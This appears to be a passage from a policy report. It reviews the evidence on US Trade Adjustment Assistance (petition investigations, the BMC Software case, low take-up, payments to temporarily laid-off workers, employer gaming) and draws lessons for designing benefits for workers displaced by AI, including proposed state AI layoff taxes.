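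AI claims would be harder to investigate than trade claims. Customs officers count imports, so a trade investigator always had some evidence that did not come from the employer, but nobody counts the work that AI takes over inside a company. The closest substitute is the software's own records. The mail-order company and its supplier could each report how many enquiries the system closed each month without an agent, and an official could compare the two figures.

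Between 2004 and 2006 the department approved 4,685 of the 7,149 petitions it investigated, or 66 per cent, as GAO reported in 2007. It decided 77 per cent within the 40 days and 95 per cent within 60. Another 12 per cent of petitions never reached an investigation, sometimes because nobody at the company was available to supply the information. An AI programme should count an employer's failure to respond in the workers' favour, as the railway merger rules do, so that a company cannot defeat a claim by withholding information.

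In fiscal 2006 officials refused just over 800 petitions. They refused 44 per cent of them because the workers did not produce an "article", the law's word for a product, which disqualified them whatever the cause of their job losses. Most of the petitions refused on this ground came from business services such as computer programming and from airport services such as aircraft maintenance. Another 27 per cent failed because officials found neither a rise in imports nor a move of production abroad.

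Workers appealed 419 of the 2,599 initial refusals over the three years, or 16 per cent, and won 135 times, nearly a third. Department officials said appeals often succeeded because workers or companies supplied information that the first investigation had not obtained. If the 2,180 refusals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 700 more groups should have qualified. That estimate is probably too high, since people with good evidence are more likely to appeal, although most petitioners had no lawyer to tell them whether their evidence was good.

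### The former employees of BMC Software

One such refusal led to a court case. In the summer of 2003, BMC Software, a large Houston company, announced that it would cut about 900 jobs worldwide. The *Houston Chronicle* reported that the company would offset some of the cuts by adding jobs in India and Israel. Four workers laid off in Houston filed a petition in late December, attaching the article and 25 pages of BMC job advertisements, most of them for posts in India and Israel.

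In January 2004 the Labor Department sent five questions to a human resources manager at BMC, including whether the workers "produce an article of any kind". She replied with sentences from the company's marketing material about "software solutions". The department denied the petition on 20 January, about four weeks after it was filed and well within the deadline, because it considered software development a service. An internal memo stated that the manager had said the workers did not make a product, but she had not said this. The official notice that an investigation had begun appeared in February, three weeks after the investigation had ended.

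The workers asked the department to reconsider and pointed out that BMC's website had an online shop. An investigator phoned the same manager, who now said that BMC made no products, did not put its software on disks and had not moved jobs abroad. The investigator did not ask her about the online shop or the advertisements, and the department refused again.

Officials asked BMC for detailed answers only after the workers sued. They learned that the Houston site copied software onto CDs and tapes in bulk and sold it in packages, that this work had shrunk, and that BMC's imports of software had grown. BMC's annual report, public since June 2003, had described the work in Houston as "manufacturing". The department approved the petition in December 2004, more than 16 months after the layoffs.

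In *Former Employees of BMC Software, Inc. v. United States Secretary of Labor* (2006), Judge Ridgway upheld the approval but criticised the whole process. Her main objection was that officials had asked the company to decide the legal question for them. By then, one of the four workers had gone more than a year without full-time work and had emptied his retirement account.

Software workers fared badly because of how the department defined an article. Based on the US tariff schedule, the list of goods on which importers may owe duty, it reasoned that an article had to be a physical thing that customs officers could inspect. It therefore counted software on a CD as an article, but not the same program sent over the internet. A programmer's claim could depend on how her employer delivered its software, which had nothing to do with why she lost her job. After a series of defeats in court, the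 department dropped the distinction in 2006, and then approved 12 of the next 21 petitions it investigated from software and related industries.

An AI programme would cover services from the start, so it would not need the word "article", but it would have to define AI. Suppose the mail-order company had paid a contractor whose software writes the replies, instead of buying its own system. The company could truthfully say that it had outsourced the work and used no AI. A definition that depends on how the company obtained the technology would repeat the CD mistake. A safer test is whether software now does the work the agents used to do, whoever owns the software.

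The questions officials ask matter as much as the definition. If an official asked the mail-order managers whether AI had caused the layoffs, they would probably repeat the word "efficiency" from their letter. They would find it harder to evade factual questions, such as how many enquiries arrived each month, how many agents the company expected to need before it bought the system, and which accounts the 60 had handled.

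Brooks-Rubin wanted investigators to question a company's lawyers instead of its personnel staff, and to gather evidence beyond the two sides' statements. The second idea is better, because lawyers may give even more guarded answers than personnel staff.

The approval of the BMC petition covered everyone the company had laid off in Houston since 23 December 2002, about a year before the petition, and anyone it laid off in the two years after the decision. That included 104 people who had lost their jobs in an earlier round of cuts. The department had refused a petition over those cuts on the same ground two months before the four workers filed theirs, and nobody had appealed. A group decision spares later claimants from proving the same facts again, but if the decision is wrong, it is wrong for all of them.

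Ridgway counted 45 such cases filed between 2002 and 2005 that the court had resolved on the merits. The department eventually approved the workers in 41, and it never won on its first investigation alone. She reasoned that refusals nobody appealed were probably no sounder, so the department was depriving thousands of workers of benefits every year. Her 90 per cent approval rate is a poor estimate for refusals in general, because several of the 45 cases depended on the software question and few workers got as far as court. The one-third success rate among all appeals is a better guide, though it is still too high.

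### Different investigators, different answers

Ridgway also wondered whether the outcome of a petition depended on which investigator received it, but found no study of the question. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, later used differences in investigators' approval rates to measure the effect of approval. Petitions were assigned to investigators more or less by chance, so two similar groups of workers from the same industry could get different decisions.

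Hyman's method estimates the gain from certification without judging which petitions deserved to succeed. Suppose a strict investigator approves 55 of every 100 similar groups and a lenient one approves 75. Over the next ten years, the workers whose petitions went to the lenient investigator earn $10,000 more on average. The two sets of workers differ only in who reviewed their petitions, so the extra earnings must come from the 20 groups in 100 that the lenient investigator approved and the strict one would have denied. The average gain for workers in those groups is $10,000 ÷ 0.20, or $50,000.

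Hyman matched 20 years of Trade Adjustment Assistance petitions with Census Bureau employment records for some 300,000 workers. Those who took up the benefits gave up about $10,000 in pay while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. Roughly a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. The yearly advantage shrank steadily and was gone by the tenth year.

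An earlier evaluation by the research firm Mathematica, which compared participants with similar unemployment claimants, found little benefit. Hyman notes that it followed people who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, so many of them finished training during a deep recession. His own comparison is more convincing because cases were assigned to investigators more or less at random, but it measures the effect only on workers whose certification depended on the investigator. Those with very strong or very weak claims might have gained more or less. The effect also reflects TAA's offer of up to two years of training as well as income support. Hyman attributes the lasting gains to the training, so an AI programme that only sent cheques should not be expected to match them.

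The choice of investigator could be worth more than a year's pay to a worker with a borderline claim. A second investigator could read every refusal before it went out. At the 2004 to 2006 rate, that would have meant about 870 extra readings a year, or fewer than four per working day. By itself, this check would make the programme more lenient, because it would catch some wrongly refused claims but none that were wrongly approved.

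Hyman's results do not show whether the strict or the lenient investigators applied the law correctly. To find out, a programme would have to reinvestigate a random sample of approvals and refusals from the beginning each year, without telling the new investigator the original decision.

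## Reaching the workers who qualify

Certification under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) gave workers only the right to apply for benefits. They still had to hear about the programme, fill in an application and, for most of the money, start a course by a deadline. Other workers were never certified because nobody had filed a petition about their layoff. According to Leibenluft, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, but fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

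The estimate of up to 2 million jobs lost to Chinese imports averages 250,000 a year over eight years, about twice the number of workers TAA covered each year. TAA also covered workers who lost jobs to trade with other countries, so it reached fewer than half of those displaced by Chinese imports.

### Layoffs without a petition

Nobody counts the layoffs that never led to a petition, so this first loss is the hardest to measure. In *Improving Trade Adjustment Assistance to Respond to the Pandemic Economy and Beyond*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Stettner (2021) cites an estimate that 1.5 million workers lost their jobs to trade between 2002 and 2007 and that officials certified 1 million of them, or about 67 per cent. In GAO's figures for 69 manufacturing industries, certified workers made up only about 42 per cent of those laid off, but some of the others had lost their jobs for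 reasons unrelated to trade. The share of trade-displaced workers whom officials certified therefore probably lies between 42 and 67 per cent, with the shortfall due to both missing petitions and refusals.

A petition depends on somebody at the workplace knowing that TAA exists. After Congress cut the allowances in 1981, applications fell sharply, and Leibenluft quotes one expert who suggested that many people thought the government had abolished the programme.

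What politicians say about a programme may also affect how many workers apply. Kim and Pelc, in *How Are Workers Compensated Following Trade Liberalization?*, matched 36,646 petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance, filed from 1990 to 2007, with local areas and measured legislators' attitudes to the programme from their votes and speeches. Among areas with similar import competition, workers filed fewer petitions where legislators spoke against the programme. The effect was strongest for petitions that workers filed themselves, without a union or employer.

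Kim and Pelc found a stronger effect where media markets match congressional districts, so that people hear more about their own representative. This makes it more likely that legislators' words discouraged workers from applying. Another possible explanation is that voters who dislike government aid elect legislators who share their view, and might not have applied anyway.

### Certified workers who took nothing

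According to the Department of Labor's *TAA Information Activities for FY 2003* (2008), officials certified groups containing an estimated 732,000 workers in the five fiscal years to 2007. About 281,000 people (38 per cent) began receiving income support and 220,000 (30 per cent) began training. These shares are approximate, because some workers in a certified group keep their jobs and others start benefits in a later year.

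The best study of eligible workers who did not participate is *Impact Estimates Regarding Nonparticipants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, by Berk and Schochet (2012). They chose 26 states at random and matched employers' lists of workers certified between November 2005 and October 2006 to unemployment insurance claims. They counted as participants only workers who received a substantial benefit, such as training, extended income support, wage insurance or help with health premiums.

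By that measure 50 per cent took part, with rates ranging from about 30 per cent in some states to more than 80 per cent in others. The average for all eligible workers is probably lower, because the sample left out anyone who had never drawn unemployment benefits.

Officials could waive the training requirement, and some states gave a waiver to nearly everyone who attended an orientation meeting. In some states, half or more of the recorded participants had received only a waiver. Administrators could therefore report high take-up without paying anyone, so an AI programme should count as participants only people who receive money or a course.

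Berk and Schochet also asked non-participants why they had not applied. People could give more than one reason, and these were the most common:

| Reason | Share of non-participants |
|---|---|
| Found a job | 36.1% |
| Did not know about TAA | 13.7% |
| Did not know how to apply | 11.5% |
| Was not interested in training | 10.4% |
| Did not expect to be eligible | 9.8% |
| Did not expect to benefit | 6.0% |
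| Former employer took them back | 3.3% |
| Too old, or retiring | 3.1% |
| Found the rules too complicated | 2.7% |

Nearly a quarter of non-participants, or about one in eight eligible workers, did not know about the programme or how to apply. Some may have received a letter and forgotten it, since the interviews took place about 29 months after they lost their jobs.

Finding a job is the most reassuring reason for not claiming aid, but it does not mean the worker lost nothing. Anyone over 50 who took a large pay cut might have qualified for wage insurance.

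Berk and Schochet compared the non-participants with similar laid-off factory workers who had no right to TAA. Non-participants were more likely to get some help with their job search (74 per cent against 66), but the same share of each group took training. Two years later, about a quarter of each group was out of work, and the groups' earnings did not differ significantly. Letters, meetings and careers advice evidently did little by themselves.

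Women, older workers and African Americans were more likely to take part in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), while Hispanic workers and people with degrees were less likely. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are office jobs held by graduates, so an AI programme run like TAA could have even lower take-up. Graduates may also find work faster, in which case some of the lower take-up would be harmless.

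### Enrolled without the main benefits

Even people who enrolled in TAA often missed much of what it offered. According to the Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program*, only about 63 per cent of the participants who left the program in the 2017 fiscal year had received training.

GAO found much lower use of two newer benefits. About 3,200 workers started receiving one of them, wage insurance, in 2006. Payments that year totaled $16.7 million, compared with a forecast of $85 million. States mostly blamed the rule that a worker had to find a new job within 26 weeks of the layoff.

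The other benefit was a tax credit for 65 per cent of health insurance premiums, which about 6,900 people began receiving in advance in fiscal 2006. In one state that GAO visited, a worker with family coverage paid about $270 a month after the credit, a quarter of her unemployment benefit. Before the credit started, she might have to pay the whole premium for up to three months. On these figures that was about $770 a month, roughly 70 per cent of her benefit, so only families with savings could afford to wait.

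### Disability insurance instead

Workers who miss out on a special programme may end up relying on general ones. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They calculated how much Chinese imports had grown in each area's industries, and used Chinese sales to other rich countries to separate the effect of China's growth from changes in American demand. They then estimated how much government payments rose for every extra $1,000 of imports per worker:

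| Payment | Rise per resident per year |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits | $18.27 |
| Social Security retirement | $10.00 |
| Social Security disability insurance | $8.40 |
| Federal income assistance | $7.20 |
| Education and training assistance | $3.71 |
| Unemployment insurance | $3.42 |
| TAA | $0.23 |
| All payments to individuals | $57.73 |

In dollar terms, disability insurance payments rose about 36 times as much as Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). TAA grew the most in percentage terms, by roughly 15 per cent, but it started from almost nothing and paid only about $2 per resident in 2007. Wage and salary income fell by $549 a year per working-age adult, far more than all the government payments replaced.

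The TAA figure is shaky because Autor and his co-authors had only state totals, which they divided among local areas in proportion to unemployment benefits. Kim and Pelc used the addresses on petitions instead and found a response between 1.7 and 3.3 times greater, but even the highest estimate is less than a dollar per resident.

TAA was meant to get people back to work, whereas people who go onto disability insurance seldom return to it. Some new disability claimants had health problems that made training unrealistic, so not all of them would have retrained if TAA had reached them. The data also cover areas rather than individuals, so they can't show which claimants would have.

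### Notice, deadlines and the cost of training

After a certification, the state asked the employer for a list of the affected workers and wrote to each of them. Employers generally cooperated, but Stettner points out that they were not required to supply phone numbers or email addresses. A letter can easily fail to reach someone who has moved to look for work. Some states sent reminders, phoned people or translated the letters into Spanish, which may explain part of the difference in take-up between states.

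Under the 2002 law, a worker who wanted extended income support had to enter training or get a waiver within 16 weeks of the layoff or eight weeks of certification, whichever was later. If those rules applied to the mail-order agents, and the company laid them off on 1 June and the union petitioned the same day, officials who took the full 40 days would certify the group on 11 July. The deadline would be 21 September. If letters arrived three weeks after certification and an orientation meeting followed two weeks later, an agent would have about five weeks to choose a course and get it approved, and many college terms would begin before the deadline.

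Nearly three-quarters of states told GAO that this deadline was a challenge. GAO suggested a single period starting from the later of the two dates, and in 2009 Congress adopted one of 26 weeks.

The training requirement kept people away. An agent with a mortgage may prefer any job now to two years on a benefit worth half her old pay, and a 61-year-old agent may doubt that a new qualification will be worth the effort. Congress had repeatedly tied income support more closely to training because many recipients took only the money, but Leibenluft notes that many workers still chose not to train.

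Distance adds to the burden of training. One successful trainee in Stettner's testimony drove 120 miles round trip to the nearest community college. TAA could pay travel costs in such cases, but it could not make up for the time spent driving. Online courses would help office workers more than people learning to repair machinery.

Stigma is harder to measure, and the survey has no separate category for it. Union critics called TAA "burial insurance", which did not encourage workers to apply. Some workers also had to choose a course while still in shock at losing a job they had held for decades. Stettner recommends paying unions and other worker groups to do outreach, because a fellow worker may find it easier to persuade people who have had little to do with government programmes or colleges. Congress set aside $1.4 million for this in 2009. Most office workers have no union, though, so an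 AI programme would need others to do the outreach.

### How the losses multiply

No single loss has to be dramatic for a programme to miss most of the people it is meant for. Suppose 1,000 workers lose their jobs to the cause that a programme covers:

| Stage | Share who get through | Workers left |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody files a petition | 60% | 600 |
| Officials approve it | 75% | 450 |
| The worker learns of the programme | 90% | 405 |
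| She enrols and receives a substantial benefit | 55% | 223 |
| She enters training | 63% | 140 |

Only 14 per cent of the workers enter training, although more than half of those who reach each stage get through it. The 60 per cent is a guess, but the 45 per cent left after approval is within the range suggested by the trade estimates. The approval rate matches the share of workers in decided petitions whom officials approved in 2017. The next two rates together give the 50 per cent take-up that Berk and Schochet found, and the last rate comes from the 2017 report on people leaving the programme.

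The table also suggests which changes would help most. If every certified worker learned of the programme, 248 people would receive a substantial benefit instead of 223. If the programme needed no petition and officials found every group themselves, the figure would be 371. If officials enrolled every certified worker automatically, it could be as high as 450. Making both of the last two changes would raise it to 750, and only the workers whom officials refused would miss out.

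### Enrolling workers automatically

Andrew Dunn, a Harvard law student writing for the labour-law site OnLabor, proposes that states enrol workers in TAA-style benefits as soon as they receive a WARN notice, so that nobody has to file a petition. But the benefit would then depend on the notice law's thresholds. By Dunn's account, New York requires notice when a layoff affects a third of an employer's workforce or at least 250 people at one site. The mail-order company laid off 60 of its 200 agents, or 30 per cent, so those agents would get no notice and no benefit. Employers also often fail to give notices they owe.

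Under Stettner's proposal, a layoff notice reporting that jobs were moving overseas would trigger an automatic petition, and the department would skip its investigation. A notice reporting that software had replaced staff could also trigger a petition, if employers can be persuaded to report it. Stettner also backs a pilot, based on a 2018 bill, that would extend TAA to workers displaced by automation, with up to $75 million over three years. At TAA's average training cost of $13,623, the full amount would train about 5,500 people and leave nothing for income support. The pilot would still rely on group certification.

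Dunn's other suggestion, building the benefits into state unemployment insurance, is stronger. Every non-participant in Berk and Schochet's sample had already drawn unemployment benefits, so the state knew who they were and had a way to pay them. When officials certified a layoff, a computer could match the employer and dates to existing claims. Extended payments would then start when the regular ones ran out, unless the worker declined or had found a job. Staff could still phone people about courses, since enrolling them automatically would not be useful.

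Leibenluft would go further and treat workers in certain high-risk occupations or industries as eligible from the day they lose their jobs, with a time limit for any approval. Combined with automatic enrolment, this would remove both the petition and the application. Officials would still need to know each claimant's occupation, which most states' wage records do not include, so the claim form would need a question about it.

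Automatic enrolment cannot reach people who never claim unemployment insurance. The freelancers and the trainees at the mail-order company would still have to apply, as would an agent who did not realise she could claim. Automatic enrolment would also cost more, so a legislature that had budgeted for TAA's usual take-up would run short. In the example above, the number of enrolled workers roughly doubles, from 223 to 450. Spending would rise by a smaller proportion, because many of the extra workers would find jobs before their regular benefits ended and never draw an extended payment.

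## Gaming, wrong payments and missed workers

Automatic enrolment would pay nearly everyone a rule covers, so mistakes in the rule would cost more. Money can reach the wrong people in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. Fraud is a deliberate lie, such as a warehouse packer claiming he answered customer enquiries. Auditors and prosecutors can deal with it. Lawful adjustment means changing one's behaviour to fit a rule or to escape it. If a programme covers layoffs until the end of February, a company that planned to cut jobs in April can cut them in February instead. Legislators can prevent this only by writing the rule differently.

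Mistargeting happens when the rule itself covers the wrong people, even if everybody is honest and nobody changes their plans. If the aim is to compensate for job losses caused by AI, an occupation list is mistargeted when it pays the 38 agents who lost their jobs with the retail client. The best-documented wrong payments under TAA were of this kind.

### Trade aid for workers on temporary layoff

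In the late 1970s most TAA recipients had not lost their jobs for good. The best evidence is a survey that Walter Corson, Walter Nicholson and colleagues at Mathematica carried out for the Labor Department. They interviewed 963 workers who had received their first trade payment in 1976 and, for comparison, 538 who had received only ordinary unemployment insurance. Richardson (1982), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance under the United States Trade Act of 1974*, analysed the results:

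| Type of job loss | Trade assistance | Unemployment insurance only |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent layoff | 25% | 57% |
| Temporary layoff | 58% | 40% |
| Shorter hours | 17% | 3% |

The special programme therefore had a smaller share of permanently displaced people than unemployment insurance, which does not try to select them. About three in five trade recipients had returned to their old firm. The workers on shorter hours are harder to classify. On average, their week fell from 41 hours to 23 and the reduction lasted 56 weeks, so many would count as displaced under a definition that includes large cuts in hours.

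GAO's *Restricting Trade Act Benefits to Import-Affected Workers Who Cannot Find a Job* (1980) found that most people received their money as a lump sum after they had gone back to work. The average wait from layoff to first payment was 488 days. It took 221 days for somebody to file a petition, 112 for officials to decide it, 87 for the worker to apply and 68 for the state to pay. Excluding retirees, GAO estimated that 206,000 of 228,000 workers were back at work at the time of its interviews. Most told GAO that the layoff had caused them no severe hardship.

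Carmakers accounted for many of these cases. GAO's *Problems in Assisting Auto Workers* (1978) explained that most layoffs in the industry were temporary, so workers had little use for training and were willing to wait for their old jobs. GAO's *Worker Adjustment Assistance Under the Trade Act of 1974 to New England* (1978) found the same pattern in that region, where state officials said the size of the allowance made people less inclined to look for work.

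The payments also matched the losses badly. Aho and Bayard (1984), in *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance*, set out the survey's estimates of how much workers had lost after counting both unemployment insurance and trade payments:

| Industry | Never recalled to the old job | Recalled at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Lost $8,000 | Gained $1,600 |
| Steel | Lost $7,100 | Gained $1,100 |
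| Other durable goods | Lost $10,600 | Gained $1,600 |
| Footwear | Lost $6,200 | Gained $200 |
| Clothing | Lost $5,600 | Lost $400 |

About 69 per cent of the trade money in these industries went to workers whose employers had recalled them, based on each group's average trade payment multiplied by its size. The table is less reliable than it looks, because the survey included only 17 car workers and eight steelworkers who were never recalled. The gains also depend on what the workers would otherwise have earned. If their pay would have grown with their industry's, the recalled car workers lost $2,400 instead of gaining $1,600. Either way, the workers who lost their jobs for good were thousands of dollars worse off.

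The law entitled recalled workers to the money, so nobody had to lie for this to happen. Richardson argues that paying them can be defended, because imports may make work in some industries less steady and repeated short layoffs are a real loss. But that loss calls for a different benefit from the one Congress had described, which was meant to help people move to new work.

GAO recommended paying trade allowances only after a worker's unemployment insurance had run out, and at the same weekly rate. Congress made both changes in 1981. The number of people receiving allowances fell from 281,426 in fiscal 1981 to 30,463 in 1982, and spending on them fell from $1.44 billion to $103 million, according to the congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *Trade Adjustment Assistance: New Ideas for an Old Program* (1987). The delay doesn't explain the whole drop, because the department was also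 rejecting far more petitions.

The delay was a good filter because officials did not have to predict which workers their employers would recall. But the lower rate also cut benefits for people who had lost their jobs permanently. An agent at the mail-order company who earned $885 a week would have received 70 per cent of that, or $619, under the old formula. If unemployment insurance replaces half her pay, the 1981 rule would give her $442, leaving her about $9,200 worse off over a year without work. An AI programme could keep the delay and then pay the higher rate. AI layoffs are probably temporary less often than layoffs at a car plant, but a company that overestimates its new system may have to rehire.

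### When the benefit encourages layoffs

A company that can lay people off at public expense has less reason to keep them. States charge employers more for unemployment insurance if they have laid off more workers, a system known as experience rating. Employers faced no such charge for TAA. Aho and Bayard argue that firms could therefore use it to finance temporary layoffs, since well-paid workers would wait for a recall instead of looking elsewhere. Richardson thought the two years of cover that came with certification could also have made employers more willing to lay people off.

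The evidence that firms did this is suggestive. Among the trade recipients in the Mathematica survey, unemployment lasted about 1.8 weeks longer when benefits replaced an extra ten percentage points of a worker's pay, compared with the usual estimate of half a week to a week for ordinary unemployment insurance. Employers delaying recalls could explain the gap, but so could workers searching less hard, and Richardson left the question open. Hyman, who found large earnings gains from certification, cautioned that his method does not capture any extra layoffs by firms that learn their workers qualify. He estimated the programme's return at between 0 and 9.1 per cent a year, though he gave reasons for thinking this range too low. His rough calculations suggested that extra layoffs were unlikely to outweigh those reasons.

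Employers may also capture part of the benefit. Many car and steel workers belonged to private, employer-financed funds that topped up unemployment insurance. Workers in the survey who drew on these funds received $1,200 on average and paid back $590 after their trade money arrived, so taxpayers in effect refunded about half of what the funds had paid out. A company today could do something similar by cutting severance pay once it knew the government would pay its staff $10,000 each.

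Experience rating would discourage both practices, but it would also do some harm to honest claimants, because an employer whose tax rises with every successful claim has a reason to dispute even valid ones. A small company that had to close would pay nothing extra, since it would have no future tax bill to raise.

### Pressure on the officials who decide

Petitions were also open to influence from legislators. In *Legislators as Lobbyists*, Ritchie and You (2019) compared records of direct contacts between members of Congress and the Labor Department with the department's decisions on trade and redistributive policies. They found that the contacts influenced decisions, and that the department was more likely to reverse an earlier decision when a legislator asked it to.

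Such a reversal may be correct, because a legislator's office can help find information that the first investigation missed. But it is unfair when only some workers get this help. Suppose officials wrongly refuse ten groups in each of two districts, and one district's representative persuades them to reverse all ten refusals there. The programme makes fewer mistakes overall, but workers in the other district lose benefits because of where they live.

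An AI programme could publish every contact from a legislator and assign reopened petitions to a new investigator, who would see any new evidence but not who sent it. This would add some weeks to a process that laid-off workers already find slow. Random checks of refused petitions would do more to help workers whose legislators take no interest in their cases.

### Naming AI and hiding it

MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* describes New Jersey's proposed AI Workforce Transition Act, which would give people displaced by AI 26 more weeks of unemployment benefits. At the state's usual rate of 60 per cent of pay, that is worth about $13,800 to an agent who earned $46,000, or $828,000 to all 60 agents. Employers would have to give 90 days' notice of AI layoffs affecting more than 25 people, with penalties of up to $3,000 per worker. A company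 that gave no notice would therefore risk up to $180,000 by naming AI as the cause afterwards. Because staff would gain much more than the company stood to lose, the two sides would have room to bargain over whether it named AI.

The same arithmetic applies to any levy smaller than the benefit. If each named worker receives $10,000 and the employer pays a $5,000 charge, the mail-order company could name AI as the reason for laying off all 60 agents and cut their severance pay by $6,000 each. The company would gain $60,000, the agents together would gain $240,000, and the public fund would lose $300,000. A charge equal to the full benefit would end the shared gain, but it would again give employers a reason to hide AI's role.

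Two state bills would have taxed companies for each job lost, without paying the money to the people who had lost them. The Mississippi Legislature's *Mississippi Human Capital Supplemental Tax Act* (2026) covered employers with 50 or more people. Each year they would pay $5,000 for each of the first ten displaced positions, $7,500 for each of the next 40, and $10,000 for each position beyond that. The rates would start at half and reach their full level in the third year. At the mail-order company, the tax would depend on how many of the 60 layoffs the managers attributed to AI:

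| Positions the company reports | Yearly tax at full rates |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0 |
| 12 | $65,000 |
| 15 | $87,500 |
| 60 | $450,000 |

The bill sets no end date, so reporting 12 positions would cost a company about $600,000 over ten years. That is too little to deter a company that would save $552,000 a year in wages, but it is a strong incentive to report zero. The chief executive or finance chief would have to certify the figures under penalty of perjury, and tax officials could audit them, but perjury is hard to prove when 12 and 15 are both defensible counts. The bill also gives laid-off workers no way to challenge the filing.

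A company could reduce the tax without lying:

- **Resignations.** For the first two years, the tax is only half as much for positions that people leave voluntarily and the company does not refill because of AI. Managers could make an agent's job unpleasant until she resigned, and she might then lose her unemployment benefits too.
- **Job categories.** Employers compare current staff with a baseline for each job category, but the bill does not define a category. Managers could combine agents and warehouse packers into one category, so that newly hired packers made up for missing agents.
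- **The baseline.** The baseline is the staff employed in the year before the AI system arrived. A company could use an agency's workers during that year and end their contracts afterwards.

The New York State Assembly's *Robot Tax Act* (2025) is simpler. It would charge a corporation once for each employee whose position technology replaced, in an amount equal to one year of the state and local taxes based on that employee's wages. For an agent on $46,000 who lives outside New York City, that is roughly $2,000 to $2,500. The bill counts "computer applications" as technology and sets no procedure for establishing that technology replaced anyone. The smaller charge gives employers less reason to hide AI's role, but it would raise less than $30,000 for the company's 12 displaced agents.

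A third bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2025), proposed a surcharge that would apply, among other cases, to corporations with more than fifteen employees displaced by AI. The mail-order company would avoid that trigger whether AI explained 12 of its layoffs or 15, and a company with 20 such layoffs could avoid it by postponing five until the following year. The amended bill, the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A5429A* (2025), still uses a threshold. A charge that rises gradually with each displaced worker would remove the incentive to stop at fifteen.

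None of these taxes has produced evidence of how employers would behave. The Mississippi bill failed on 25 February 2026, less than four weeks after its introduction, according to LegiPlex's *Mississippi 2026 Regular Session All Bills* (2026). LegiList's *A 3719* (2025) showed New York's robot tax still in committee, with no action listed since January 2026.

Another New York bill shows the limits of fining employers that don't report. Legislators voted in June 2026 to make large and publicly traded companies report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices. According to The Post-Journal's *Legislature Passes AI Reporting Requirement* (2026), companies that failed to file would pay $500 a day, which amounts to $182,500 over a year. In August the bill was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. A fine of this size should make companies file, but they could avoid it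 by reporting that AI had no effect. Checking a company's answers against its own records would be more effective, but workers at firms that keep few records could wait months while officials looked for other proof.

### Retitled jobs and index scores

With an occupation list, disputes shift from why a job ended to what the job was. The official code depends on the work, not the title, so changing a packer's job title would not make them eligible. But suppose the mail-order company knows it will have to lay off 20 warehouse packers because the retail client is leaving. Managers could move them to the enquiry desk for their last two weeks and record them as customer-service agents. Each would then receive $10,000, at no cost to the company.

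The obvious defence against gaming is to use the occupation that the employer recorded a year before the layoff. But this rule would exclude an agent who lost her job to AI eight months after she was hired. It would hurt young workers most, since they change jobs often.

Employers can do little to manipulate an exposure index, but groups with money at stake would have reason to dispute its scores. An occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks and a score of 0.475 would fall just under a cut-off of 0.5. If raters changed one task from 0.5 to 1, the score would reach 0.5 and everyone laid off from the occupation would qualify. If employers laid off 5,000 people a year from that occupation, that one rating would be worth $50 million a year. Unions and trade associations would have good reason to hire experts to argue about the rating. So would AI companies, some of which supply the usage records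 behind the newer indices, if the programme charged them or their customers.

Legislators would probably try to influence exposure scores too. Miler and Allee (2018), in *When Free Traders Become Protectionists*, point out that members of Congress vote on few trade bills but regularly take part in cases at the International Trade Commission, which makes technical findings about imports. Exposure scores would be similar technical findings. The U.S. Senate text of Senator Warner's bill would also give interested parties a formal role, with businesses and labour groups each holding a third of the appointed seats on the board that identifies the occupations most likely to change. Their members know the work better than economists do, which is a reason to consult them but not to let them set scores.

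Tapering the benefit would reduce the gain from manipulating a rating. If payments rose steadily from nothing at a score of 0.4 to $10,000 at 0.6, the same change in one rating would add $1,250 per worker instead of $10,000, or $6.25 million a year instead of $50 million. But a worker in an occupation scoring 0.5 would receive only $5,000, however badly AI had hurt her. Another defence is to fix the formula before anyone knows which occupations will pass, then leave the scores unchanged until the next edition. Workers in an occupation that AI took over soon afterwards would have to wait for that edition.

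### Five rules applied to 1,000 workers

Suppose employers lay off 1,000 people, 200 of them because of AI, and the benefit is $10,000 per person. The numbers of people paid in the following table are illustrative assumptions. They reflect patterns in the evidence, such as employers' reluctance to name AI as the cause of layoffs, but nobody has measured them for an AI programme.

| Rule | Displaced by AI and paid | Others paid | Total cost | Cost per AI-displaced worker reached |
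|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's statement | 20 | 8 | $280,000 | $14,000 |
| Petition | 80 | 40 | $1.2 million | $15,000 |
| Occupation list | 120 | 200 | $3.2 million | $26,667 |
| Exposure index | 150 | 280 | $4.3 million | $28,667 |
| Cause-blind benefit | 200 | 800 | $10 million | $50,000 |

Employers' statements have the lowest average cost, but they miss 180 of the 200 workers. The average also doesn't show how much it costs to reach each additional worker. Moving from petitions to the index reaches 70 more people for an extra $3.1 million, or about $44,000 each. Moving from the index to the cause-blind benefit reaches the last 50 for another $5.7 million, or $114,000 each.

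The results depend heavily on the assumption that AI displaced 200 of the 1,000 workers. That is close to AI's share of the job cuts that Challenger counted in 2026, but Challenger's AI cuts amount to only about 6 per cent of all displaced workers. Trade's share was even smaller in the late 1990s. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance: A Flawed Program*, 2.1 per cent of laid-off workers who claimed unemployment insurance between 1997 and 1999 had lost their jobs to imports or a move overseas. If AI had displaced only 20 of the 1,000, and each rule caught the same share of each group as before, petitions would cost about $71,000 for every AI-displaced worker reached, the occupation list $214,000 and the cause-blind benefit $500,000.

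Take-up changes the comparison again. Suppose half of those entitled claim when they need a petition and an application, while automatic payment reaches 90 per cent:

| Rule | Take-up | Displaced by AI and paid | Displaced by AI and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's statement | 90% | 18 | 182 |
| Petition | 50% | 40 | 160 |
| Occupation list | 90% | 108 | 92 |
| Exposure index | 90% | 135 | 65 |
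| Cause-blind benefit | 90% | 180 | 20 |

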